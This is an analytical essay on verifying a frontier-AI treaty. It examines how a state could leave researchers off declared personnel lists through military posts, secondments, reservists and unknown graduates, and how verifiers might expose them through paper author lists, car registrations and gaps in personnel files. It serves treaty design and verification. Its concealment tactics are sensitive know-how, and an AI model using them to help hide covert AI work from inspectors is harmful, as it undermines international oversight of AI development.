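# How a state could keep frontier AI researchers off a treaty's personnel lists, and what would reveal them

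## What would a declared list of AI personnel contain, and why would a state leave people off it?

A personnel declaration is a formal statement from a state to the other parties to an international agreement, naming the people whose work the agreement covers. In an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose systems), most of these covered persons would be researchers and engineers who invent and test ways of building new models. The state would compile the list because only a government can require companies, universities and ministries to report their staff. A verifier, which could be an international body, a rival state or both, would then check the list.

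States have declared weapons and facilities to each other for about a century. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed their capital ships. Alongside START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, the two sides exchanged classified site coordinates, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their production plants. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite all three as precedents for a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

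Those precedents are lists of things, but AI negotiators have a reason to consider listing people too, because a model's abilities depend on its training methods as well as on the number of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained three years from now with the most computation a cap allows would match one that needs 27 times as much today. Limits on chips do little to stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, and a list of those researchers is one conceivable remedy.

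### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be correct, meaning that every entry is true, without being complete, meaning that nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose a state has 450 covered persons and declares 400 of them, giving each one's real name, employer and job title. The verifier can visit all 400 without finding an error, and will learn nothing about the other 50. A list can also be complete but incorrect, for example if it names all 450 people but describes 50 who train frontier models as medical-imaging specialists.

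To find people missing from the list, the verifier needs names from other sources. Suppose a state leaves 50 of its 450 covered persons off the list, and the verifier independently comes across 20 of the 450 at conferences or in the author lists of old papers. If all 450 were equally likely to turn up, the chance of finding all 20 on the list would be only about 9 per cent, so a fairly small outside sample ought to expose a gap of this size. But the state chooses whom to hide, and it will prefer people the verifier is unlikely to come across, which makes the gap harder to detect.

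### What the drafts ask for

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, have written the most detailed treaty text so far, and it treats chips and people very differently. Under Article V, each state has 120 days from entry into force to give the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's international inspectorate, a register of its larger chip clusters. A cluster counts if its capacity exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. The state must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get the inspectorate's approval.

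Article IX deals with people, and it is much looser. Its subject is restricted research, meaning research that the treaty would ban or place under monitoring, such as better methods for training general-purpose models or designs for more efficient AI chips. The article tells the inspectorate to develop ways of verifying the restrictions and says that these "could include" three things:

- interviews, conducted by the United States and China, with researchers who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it;
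- monitoring of those researchers' employment status;
- auditors from the two countries, embedded in selected high-risk organisations.

Each state must also set up or empower an agency that keeps in touch with such researchers at home. The article does not require a state to send their names abroad. Some sort of list has to exist for the second measure to work, because nobody can monitor the employment of unidentified people. But the text does not specify who would draw it up, what it would contain or when it would be due. As a precedent for employment monitoring, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. The center relied on giving scientists something useful to do, which is quite different from keeping a compulsory register.

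A personnel register modeled on Article V would presumably list each person's name, unique identifier, employer, place of work, a description of their work and perhaps their project or team. Most of this carries over easily from chips, but the transfer rule does not, because under it a researcher would need an international body's permission to change jobs.

Scher (2026), the draft's lead author, expects in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an agreement would require organisations and individuals at significant risk of doing restricted research to declare themselves to the verification authorities and accept monitoring. This is closer to a personnel declaration than anything in the 2025 text. But the duty falls on researchers and their employers, and a researcher in a secret state programme will come forward only if the state allows it or the researcher defies it. Other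 proposals leave people out altogether. The model US–China deal that Daley (2026) analyses in *Proving the Negative* would have the two countries declare large training runs in advance.

No AI agreement now in force is known to require a list of researchers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is not an agreement between states. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names its corporate signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. Axios reported that the dialogue the United States announced with China the same month came with a channel for AI incidents. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries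 and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. None of these commitments obliges a government to name its staff, so a declared list of AI personnel is still hypothetical, and the evidence about how states would treat one comes from other fields and from people who have tried to design the checks.

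### Why absence is hard to prove

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most thorough of those design efforts, and it is pessimistic about verifying personnel. Its starting point is that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and even then doubt remains. The same goes for staff. A state can give a credible account of what a particular team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team exists.

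For chips, verifiers can partly get around this problem. The total stock of computing power is roughly known, so the more of it the declared activities account for, the less remains for undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would make this calculation unreliable. There is no comparable figure for people who could do frontier AI research. Universities train new ones every year, others move in from neighbouring fields, and people have no equivalent of a chip's serial number. Harack and colleagues judge that monitoring the relevant people is "likely infeasible and faces significant strategic problems", and they give their reasons in an appendix.

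The appendix describes controls that a state might place on its personnel and then offer for inspection, including background checks, bans on parallel employment, limits on travel and contacts, rules about permitted devices, and secrecy laws. Governments know how to run such controls; the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, restricted its scientists' travel and contacts. It is difficult to prove to an outsider that there are no hidden controls as well. A government could disclose in detail how it manages a laboratory's staff and still steer them covertly through loyalty tests and threats. States have many such ways to control their own people and usually no credible way to give them up.

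Measures strict enough to rule this out would either limit personal liberty more than a liberal country could accept or give the verifier too much information unrelated to compliance. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff, in which the openness that reassures a rival can also reveal a state's weaknesses.

Harack and colleagues also consider using AI to monitor key researchers. A suitably trained system with access to everything these researchers do might be able to judge whether they were complying. But someone would still have to show that no other researchers mattered, which is the completeness problem again, and a system with that much access would be a very valuable target for foreign spies. Harack and colleagues conclude that the effort may be better spent on monitoring hardware, which is comparatively easy to count in full.

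The verdict of "likely infeasible" partly reflects the report's deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which are meant to ensure that whatever it finds workable will hold up against a determined cheat. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think the world has few enough top AI researchers that governments might track a significant fraction of them. Aaron Scher contributed to both documents, though the Oxford-led report cautions that its authors do not all endorse every claim in it. The two positions are compatible, because the significant fraction would be people like the 400 in the example above, while Harack and colleagues are worried about the 50.

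They nevertheless favour building agreements around declarations, because a verifier can then look for evidence that contradicts what a state has declared. A machine-learning researcher's presence at an army computing centre might be notable without a list, but the state would have to explain it if it had declared a list that left the researcher out.

### Motives for leaving people off

The obvious motive for leaving people off the list is to hide a violation. The measures in Article IX all begin from researchers and organisations that the verifier already knows about, so being listed can lead to an interview or an employment check. A state with a covert project, meaning frontier AI work hidden from the verifier, would want its staff to avoid these checks. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less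 confident that it would notice a small one, which might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

A state with no such project also has a reason to omit people, which is to protect ordinary military secrets. A signals-intelligence unit, for example, might adapt existing models to translate intercepted messages. Its staff may break no rule and still work closely enough to restricted research to count as covered persons. Listing them would disclose the unit's size, location and skills. Harack and colleagues note that even the home or work address of someone in an important role may matter to national security. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, and their draft allows gentler methods for sensitive sites.

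A list also reveals more than its entries. Daley warns that an analyst can combine narrow compliance data with power consumption, satellite images, publications and hiring to work out a rival's development schedule, and that a state must consider what future AI systems will extract from data stored today. Names are unusually useful for this because each one leads to papers, former colleagues and past employers.

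Article X of the draft treaty requires the inspectorate to pass everything it receives, including declarations, to the United States and China without filtering. Both countries would run their own verification efforts, built on their existing intelligence services. If the parties added a personnel list, the treaty would therefore require the names of American researchers to go to Chinese intelligence and the names of Chinese researchers to go to American intelligence.

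Intelligence services could use such a list to recruit. After the Second World War the United States ran a secret programme, Project Overcast, to hire German rocket engineers, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 American visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with weapons-related or other high-technology expertise. AI researchers could be recruited in similar ways. *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) cites research showing that about a quarter of the researchers behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (roughly 50 of 200) had spent time at American academic institutions. Frazier reasons that Washington could have slowed the company by monitoring those 50 and impeding their return to China, but does not recommend doing so.

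The most serious fear is that listed researchers will be attacked. Frazier cites the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, who count more than 100 nuclear scientists whom adversaries have captured, threatened, injured or killed since 1944. Four Iranian nuclear scientists died in alleged assassinations between 2010 and 2012. In June 2025 Israeli forces killed nine of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in attacks that, by Frazier's account, targeted at least ten. A government with that experience has reason to fear that any list it gives inspectors will reach whoever selects the targets, and this fear can affect whom it declares even if no inspector has ever leaked a name.

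Frazier extends the argument from nuclear scientists to AI researchers by analogy, and acknowledges the analogy's limits. Nuclear scientists typically work for the state on weapons alone, whereas most AI experts have private employers and divide their time between commercial and defence products. Frazier gives no case of an AI researcher attacked for their work. Frazier also supposes that America's adversaries already keep detailed lists of its best AI experts. If so, declaring a famous laboratory head adds little risk, because those adversaries already know the name. A state has the strongest protective reason to leave off capable people whom outsiders have never heard of, who are also the people a verifier would most like to know about.

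### What an omission proves

If a treaty required states to declare their AI personnel, deliberately leaving someone off the list would be a breach whatever the motive, but it would not prove that the state was running a covert project. From outside, a state hiding its leader's security arrangements can look much like one hiding a weapon. Harack and colleagues recount that in the 1990s Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack his regime.

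Some omissions would not be deliberate. If the earlier list of 400 were updated every 90 days, and a fifth of the staff left and were replaced each year, about 20 newcomers would be missing by the end of each period. The definition of a covered person could also change between updates. In urgent cases, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the inspectorate change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days before the treaty's governing council must approve the change. People whose work was unrestricted could therefore belong on the list a day later.

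An omission from the list is weaker evidence of a covert project if states without one also leave people off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier puts the chance that a state has a covert project at 10 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of states with a project would leave people off the list, and that 40 per cent of states without one would do the same out of secrecy, fear or bad record-keeping. A verifier that discovers an omission should then raise its estimate from 10 per cent to 20, which is enough to justify questions but hardly an accusation. If only 5 per cent of states without a project left people off, the estimate should rise to about 67 per cent.

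Under Article XI of the draft, the first step after a complaint is to seek an explanation. The state that receives the complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. But an answer such as "we were protecting this person" is hard to test after the fact, so it matters a lot whether a treaty can make innocent omissions rare.

Harack and colleagues describe a technique for sensitive facilities, cryptographic escrow, that might help here. It lets a state commit to a piece of information without revealing it. The state could take the entry for each person it wants to protect, add a long random number so that nobody can test guesses, and compute a digital fingerprint of the result. It would hand over only the fingerprints. If the verifier later came across someone missing from the open list, the state could reveal that one entry and its random number, and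 the verifier could check that they match a fingerprint deposited earlier.

Harack and colleagues warn that the contents of an escrow may be false, and that a lie could go unnoticed for a long time if nobody opens any of it. An escrow also doesn't make a list complete, because a state can leave the same 50 people out of the sealed entries. But a state that had been offered a safe way to declare its most exposed researchers could no longer explain a missing name as a way to protect the person.

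## How many people would a hidden AI project need?

The figure of 50 hidden researchers in the earlier example was invented. A real covert project might have five people or several hundred. Its size matters to a verifier because each extra recruit is another person whose absence somebody could notice. Nobody has systematic data on the size of secret AI teams, so the best available guide is the number of staff at companies that work openly.

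### Counting the people behind known models

Scher and colleagues collected contributor lists for six models. OpenAI credited 470 people with GPT-5, Google 1,135 with Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 with Llama 3. The Chinese lists are shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The six lists total 2,708 names. Anthropic and xAI gave too little detail for a count. To allow for them and for other companies with enough talent, Scher and colleagues estimate the research staff of top AI companies at on the order of 5,000 people.

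The contributor lists are only a rough guide to how many people a state would need. The longest is nearly seven times as long as the shortest, although all six are for general-purpose language models. Part of that gap probably comes from how generously each company credits contributors. Companies also build products for the public, which a covert project can skip.

In the more recent *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution counted 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers, the latest of which appeared with its V4 model in April 2026. Only 31 of them are on all seven papers, so a single model would not have needed a team of 356.

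David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab in 2025, guessed that the number of people worth trusting "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model was "sub-150". Scher and colleagues cite his remark to support their view that a group in the hundreds is critical to frontier development. Luan was counting trustworthy leaders, though, and a project might need only a few of them, plus a larger group to carry out the work.

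### What the work consists of

The kinds of specialist a project needs are easier to identify than their number. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 methods used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and sorted them into six categories, which correspond roughly to jobs: changing a model's internal design, changing the procedure by which it learns, preparing the training data, writing software that gets more out of each chip, spreading the training over thousands of chips, and running small experiments to predict how a larger model will turn out. Barnett leaves out post-training, the later stage that makes a raw model useful, but a state that wanted a working system would need people for that too. It would also need technicians and guards to build, run and protect the data centre, but they would probably not be covered persons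 because they do no AI research.

A state would need all of these people only if it meant to train a frontier model in secret. If it wanted to keep finding better methods after its rivals had stopped, it could manage with people who propose and test ideas, plus a few engineers. It could put off the big training run until it was ready to leave the treaty.

Barnett's figures suggest that the smaller project could make considerable progress. For each method, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the capacity of the hardware. About half of the 36 methods could have been developed on eight H100 chips, and about half needed no more total computation than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration only above 16 H100s. At the chip speeds that draft assumes, eight H100s could do the computation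 needed to train GPT-2 in about a day and a half. Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

The usual reply is that researchers must test ideas at scale before anyone can rely on them. Barnett counted only the experiments that reached the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed each method in large models. Scher says practitioners report that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones.

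The methods also differ widely in value. In experiments summarised in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 91 per cent of the total efficiency gain when the results are extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. One was the move from an older kind of network to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better rule for balancing model size against training data. Most of the other methods gave small gains that were the same at every scale and together came to less than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly finds that DeepSeek-V3's most effective innovations work best at scale.

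But the Transformer also appears in Barnett's catalogue, and its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. Most of its value showed only later, in larger models. A small hidden team could make a similar discovery without being able to tell how valuable it was.

The gains that such a team could both find and confirm are more modest. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used small language models to test methods that help at any scale. Together, the methods cut the computation needed by up to a factor of 3.5. At the rate quoted earlier, the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so a 3.5-fold saving equals a little over a year of progress.

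The amount of hardware used to develop new methods is also growing. Barnett finds that it has more than doubled each year and projects a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips are probably easy to find but are unsure about 1,000, so a team that followed normal research practice would be approaching the scale at which intelligence services have a chance of detecting it. But a covert team would have good reason to economise, and Barnett expects researchers who are short of chips to run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner.

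### The chance of going unnoticed

Suppose a verifier tracks 60 per cent of a state's frontier AI experts and, over the life of a covert project, notices 10 per cent of the disappearances among them. An expert recruited at random then has a 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent, chance of drawing the verifier's attention. If the recruits' risks are independent, the chance that the verifier notices none of *n* recruits is 0.94^n.

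| Experts recruited | Chance that the verifier notices none of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 31 | 15% |
| 150 | 0.01% |

Once a project has twelve recruits, the verifier is more likely than not to notice that at least one is missing. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how monitoring that misses 94 per cent of individuals can still be very good at catching a large team. Noticing an absence is a long way from finding a project, because people also drop out of sight for innocent reasons. Many would do so at the start of an agreement. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, which implies thousands of experts changing jobs at about the same time.

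These results depend heavily on the assumption that the verifier notices or misses each recruit independently. But one agency would probably move all the recruits and explain their absence in the same way, which would tend to work for all of them or for none. Suppose the verifier sees a 50 per cent chance that it notices 20 per cent of followed experts who vanish, and a 50 per cent chance that it notices none because the state has found a way round its monitoring. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of missing all 20 recruits rises from 29 per cent to 54 per cent. The chance of missing all 150 rises from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent, because for a large team nearly everything depends on whether the monitoring works at all.

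Links between recruits can also help the verifier. Ten people who leave one laboratory in the same month are more conspicuous than ten who leave different laboratories over several years, so leaving together would raise each person's risk of detection above 6 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the state picks its experts at random, which it has no reason to do. If it hires only new graduates unknown to the verifier, the share of recruits under observation falls from 60 per cent to zero, and the chance of going unnoticed is 100 per cent whether the team has 5 members or 150. A mixed team is more realistic. With 10 established experts and 140 unknown graduates, the chance is 0.94^10, or 54 per cent, because only the experts add risk.

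A hidden project's chance of detection depends mainly on how many recognisable people it needs. If Luan is roughly right that there are fewer than 150 leaders, a verifier could try to follow all of them closely. If it succeeded and noticed half of the leaders who vanished, a project that needed five of them would have about a 3 per cent chance of escaping attention. But following well-known leaders would achieve very little if the state can train capable ones whom outsiders have never heard of.

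### Could unknown graduates do the work?

At least at the centre of the project, DeepSeek had people whom a verifier could have known about beforehand. Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), rejected the story, prompted by DeepSeek's success in early 2025, that inexperienced staff had caught up with the American companies. The core group of 31 averaged more than 1,500 citations each. A few prominent members pulled up that average, but even the median of roughly 700 citations makes a researcher easy to find.

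A roster of the wider staff can go out of date quickly. Johnston and Zegart's pool grew from 223 authors to 356 in about a year, even though they had tightened their criteria for inclusion. At least 133 of the 356 were therefore missing from the earlier pool, so a verifier using a spring 2025 roster could have lacked more than a third of the names.

Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271 of the authors. Of these, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, including 10 of the core 31. An American verifier would have no visa file or university record for most such people, and would have to rely on Chinese sources or its own intelligence. The remaining 85 authors, nearly a quarter of the pool, had no known affiliation. An intelligence service would find affiliations for more of them than two academics could. Even so, the 60 per cent coverage assumed above may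 be optimistic for a foreign verifier, since all these authors put their names on published papers and did nothing to hide.

The 80 authors with a past American affiliation are at the other extreme. They average 4,108 citations, and most now work in China. American officials could follow these people most easily, but doing so would reveal nothing if they stayed in visible jobs while a covert project hired from the rest.

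DeepSeek's case doesn't show how well a team of complete unknowns would do, because the company never had to rely on one. It does show how quickly open work makes researchers visible. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in 2025 and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers adopted the company's methods so quickly. A graduate who joined a covert project would gain no such record and would remain as obscure as when they were recruited.

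A state planning such a project would thus have to trade experience against concealment. It could use fewer known experts by giving each of them more junior staff to supervise, and now also by giving them AI systems.

### When AI does part of the research

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project needs both human experts and chips until AI systems can do the research without those experts, after which, in Scher's words, "only compute is needed".

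Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that this point has not arrived. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says humans remain involved even where AI has taken over some components.

It is easy to read too much into that finding, because work can still involve people while needing far fewer of them. Suppose nine in ten of a company's code changes still need a human to steer them, but an engineer who used to finish 10 changes a week now steers AI agents through 40. A quarter of the staff could then handle the same volume of work, with nine in ten changes still needing a human.

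Evidence from November points to faster change. The News International (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In the article, the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so a human could still be steering most of the changes.

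The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed performance data, staffing figures and surveys at Anthropic over 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

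The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, and Anthropic seems to expect it to rise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

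METR measured speed, which can be roughly converted into the headcount a verifier needs. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. If progress is also proportional to the number of researchers, 83 people with these tools could do what 150 did without them. If all 83 were experts with the 6 per cent risk assumed earlier, their chance of all going unnoticed would be about 0.6 per cent, so the project would still almost certainly be noticed.

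Progress is probably less than proportional to staff, because researchers compete for the same chips and ideas, so a given speed-up from the tools replaces more people. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, 46 people with the tools could match the original 150, and their chance of going unnoticed would be about 6 per cent. If progress were proportional to staff and the tools multiplied it by 10, 15 people would be enough, and their chance of going unnoticed would be about 40 per cent. Today's speed-up is therefore too small to hide a large team of known experts, though a few more years of improvement might change that.

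A covert team would not necessarily get the same gains as Anthropic. Anthropic has many chips to run both its AI agents and the experiments they propose, whereas a group with 16 H100s might soon have more ideas than it could test. The team would also need a capable model running on chips the verifier does not monitor. Scher doubts that this requirement would stop a determined state, because running a model takes relatively few chips and company security probably wouldn't prevent a well-resourced government from stealing one.

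If AI systems eventually take over the research entirely, a state could truthfully declare every covered person and still run a covert project. No researchers would be missing from the list, so the verifier would have to look for the chips.

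## Could researchers be placed in military units or intelligence agencies?

Armies and intelligence agencies are an obvious place for a state to employ researchers on a covert project, because they already have guarded buildings, vetting systems and a legal right to keep their staff secret. In the United States, for example, the CIA Act of 1949 exempts the CIA from any law that would require it to disclose the names, titles, salaries or number of its employees.

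A state could use this kind of secrecy in two ways. It could negotiate an exemption from declaring security staff. Or it could agree to declare everyone but leave these people off the list, knowing that the verifier has no staff directory to check it against.

A blanket exemption for security staff would make their absence from a state's list uninformative. In the earlier example, an omission raised the verifier's estimate of a covert project from 10 per cent to 20, because states without one omitted people less often than states with one. Under a blanket exemption, every state would leave its security staff off, whether or not it had a covert project. If a verifier then found an undeclared researcher at a defence ministry, its estimate would stay at 10 per cent unless the person's identity or work gave it some other reason for suspicion.

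### Transfers, secondments and reservists

In a full transfer, a researcher resigns from a company or university and joins the agency. The state gets all of the researcher's time and can control their contacts and devices. But the researcher stops publishing papers and giving conference talks, which a verifier might notice. The researcher also gives up a public career and probably a good deal of pay.

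Russia has placed former corporate IT specialists in at least one secret military unit. The Moscow Times' *Investigation Names Russians Coordinating Deadly Ukraine Strikes* (2022) reports that Bellingcat, The Insider and Der Spiegel identified at least 33 military engineers, most of them young, at the Main Computation Center of the General Staff, which selected targets for missile strikes in Ukraine. Some had come from corporate IT jobs. Outsiders could name the unit's members even though it was only about as large as DeepSeek's core group of 31.

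A researcher on secondment is lent to the agency but usually stays on the payroll of their company or university, which can go on declaring them under the job title in their contract. There is no formal departure to notice, and each organisation can assume that the other will report the person's real work. Secrecy is weakest at the home employer, where colleagues will see that the researcher has stopped coming to meetings and will have to keep quiet about it.

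Reserve service changes the public record least, because the person keeps a real civilian job and works for the military part-time. In one public example, the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve on 13 June 2025, according to its *Army launches Detachment 201* (2025). MeriTalk lists them as Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024.

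The Army commissioned three more tech executives in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook AI Research. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) says the first four had advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defences against drones, and that officers can serve without giving up their civilian careers. The Army has also cut the time needed to bring in such recruits from more than 18 months to about six. The Navy plans to commission tech executives too, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

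The Army published all seven names and held a public ceremony for the second group, and the officers are senior advisers who would not necessarily count as covered persons. But under the scheme, one person can lawfully hold a post at a frontier AI company and another in the Army. A declaration that listed Bosworth's employer as Meta would be true but would omit his Army post. A verifier may therefore have every reservist's name and still not know about their military job.

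Since 2018, the Chinese military has hired many of its civilian specialists through a national public examination. Open recruitment like this leaves advertisements and application records. A secret unit in either country could avoid leaving this evidence by approaching people privately.

Part-time service is an inefficient way to staff a covert project. The traditional American reserve commitment of one weekend a month and two weeks a year comes to about 38 days, roughly a sixth of a full-time working year, so a state would need about 60 reservists to do the work of ten full-time experts. If each person who knew about the project had a 1 per cent chance per year of accidentally revealing it, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10 per cent with ten experts and 45 per cent with 60 reservists. A state would probably use reservists for occasional advice and transfer the people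 who did the daily work to full-time posts.

### Why inspectors are weakest here

Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive computing sites, with more automation, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security when inspectors do enter. The checks must still establish that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work. Scher and colleagues think these terms will make the treaty easier for militaries to accept, but acknowledge that other parties may see the different rules as unfair.

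This compromise suits chips better than people. Harack and colleagues describe monitoring hardware that would let an army show that its chips comply with a treaty without revealing even their location. They also argue that an inspector walking through an AI data centre will see little except the building's layout, the machines and the cables, which are what the inspector needs to see. In a military research office, the inspector would have to talk to the staff or read their work, and either could expose the site's secrets. Article IX, which covers researchers, has no separate rules for sensitive sites, so negotiators would still have to decide whether its interviews and embedded auditors applied inside military bases.

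Where inspectors cannot go, a verifier would normally rely on spies and satellites. But Scher and colleagues give work inside military facilities as their example of activities that states may be unable to observe in a rival country. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit at another party's request, could in principle reach a base, but the requesting state would first need credible information pointing there.

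Chip sales records might reveal a base when staff records don't. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes got their chips through traceable channels at some point in the supply chain. This would work best for large clusters, because it would be easy to miss a purchase of the few chips needed for small experiments.

Harack and colleagues also advise states not to put AI infrastructure next to sensitive military assets, because an inspector who comes to see one may learn about the other. The parties could extend this advice to researchers by agreeing to keep all covered research out of closed bases. Any such research on a base would then be a breach, and inspectors would have less reason to ask for access to the rest of the site. This arrangement would be hard to apply to the signals-intelligence unit described earlier.

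### A car registered at the office

Ordinary paperwork, such as a car registration, can connect people in secret units to their workplace. In October 2018 the Dutch military intelligence service named four officers of the GRU, its Russian counterpart. Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018) describes how the investigative group looked for the four in a Russian car-ownership database. It found one of them, Alexey Morenets, listed as the user or owner of a Lada in 2011. The car was registered at Komsomolsky Prospekt 20 in Moscow, which is also the address of Unit 26165, the GRU's cyber-warfare department according to Dutch and American law enforcement. Bellingcat then searched for other vehicles registered at that address and found 305 people.

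An address is weaker evidence than a job title. Some of the 305 may have been clerks or drivers, and others may have left the unit long before. Infosecurity Magazine was right to include "possible" in its headline, *Investigation Uncovers 300+ Possible GRU Officers*.

The method can also miss people. After American authorities indicted six GRU hackers in 2020, Bellingcat looked for them in another leaked registration database (*Russian Vehicle Registration Leak Reveals Additional GRU Hackers*, 2020). It matched three to FBI records by their biographical details, although one date of birth differed by 20 days. These matches pointed to the address of another GRU unit, 74455. But a fourth hacker, Yuri Andrienko, had registered his car at a different GRU address, so a search of the unit's address would have missed him.

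One recognisable recruit to a covert AI project could expose many unknown ones. The earlier calculation for a mixed team of experts and graduates assumed that the graduates added no risk. But if the team shares a building whose address gets into staff records, a verifier that traces one expert there may also be able to look up the graduates.

A state that has learned from the GRU's car registrations can forbid its staff to use their work address. It would have to enforce the rule across every record that outsiders might obtain, and it could not recall leaked copies of old records. The entry for Morenets was seven years old when Bellingcat found it. A new unit at a new address would be safer, provided none of its staff brought an old registration with them.

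### Missing from the files

In the American case, a missing record could help identify a spy. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees. According to CNN (2015), the breach compromised the personal data of 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The stolen data included records on State Department employees, but the Washington Examiner's *OPM breach forces CIA agents out of Beijing* (2015) explains that it did not cover people with the highest level of clearance, such as undercover officers. Anyone who had the files could compare them with the staff list of an American embassy, and someone who appeared to be a diplomat but had no file might well be a spy.

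HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* bases its account of the withdrawal on current and former officials, who called it a precaution. The officials spoke anonymously and the CIA declined to comment, according to VOA (2015). DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* (2015) notes that Beijing denied any part in the theft. If the reports are right, the CIA thought the comparison was dangerous enough to justify disrupting its own work in Beijing. The reports do not establish that anyone in China had made the comparison or identified any officer.

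A comparison like this works best on a small group with nearly complete records. Suppose 20 of an embassy's 200 apparent diplomats are intelligence officers with no file, and poor record-keeping has lost the files of 5 per cent of the other 180. The comparison would flag 29 people, 69 per cent of them intelligence officers. If 50 of 5,000 AI researchers were secretly working for the state, and files were lost at the same rate, it would flag about 298 people, and only 17 per cent of them would be the hidden researchers.

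An exemption for security staff would create the same kind of gap in a treaty's personnel list. If a state declared all of its civilian researchers but left out those who work for the army, a rival that obtained a research campus's entry records could cross off every declared name and look closely at whoever remained. The complete civilian list would make the army researchers easier to identify. The state could close the gap by listing them under plausible civilian jobs, much as some military scientists have claimed civilian affiliations in their publications.

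### Defining people by their work

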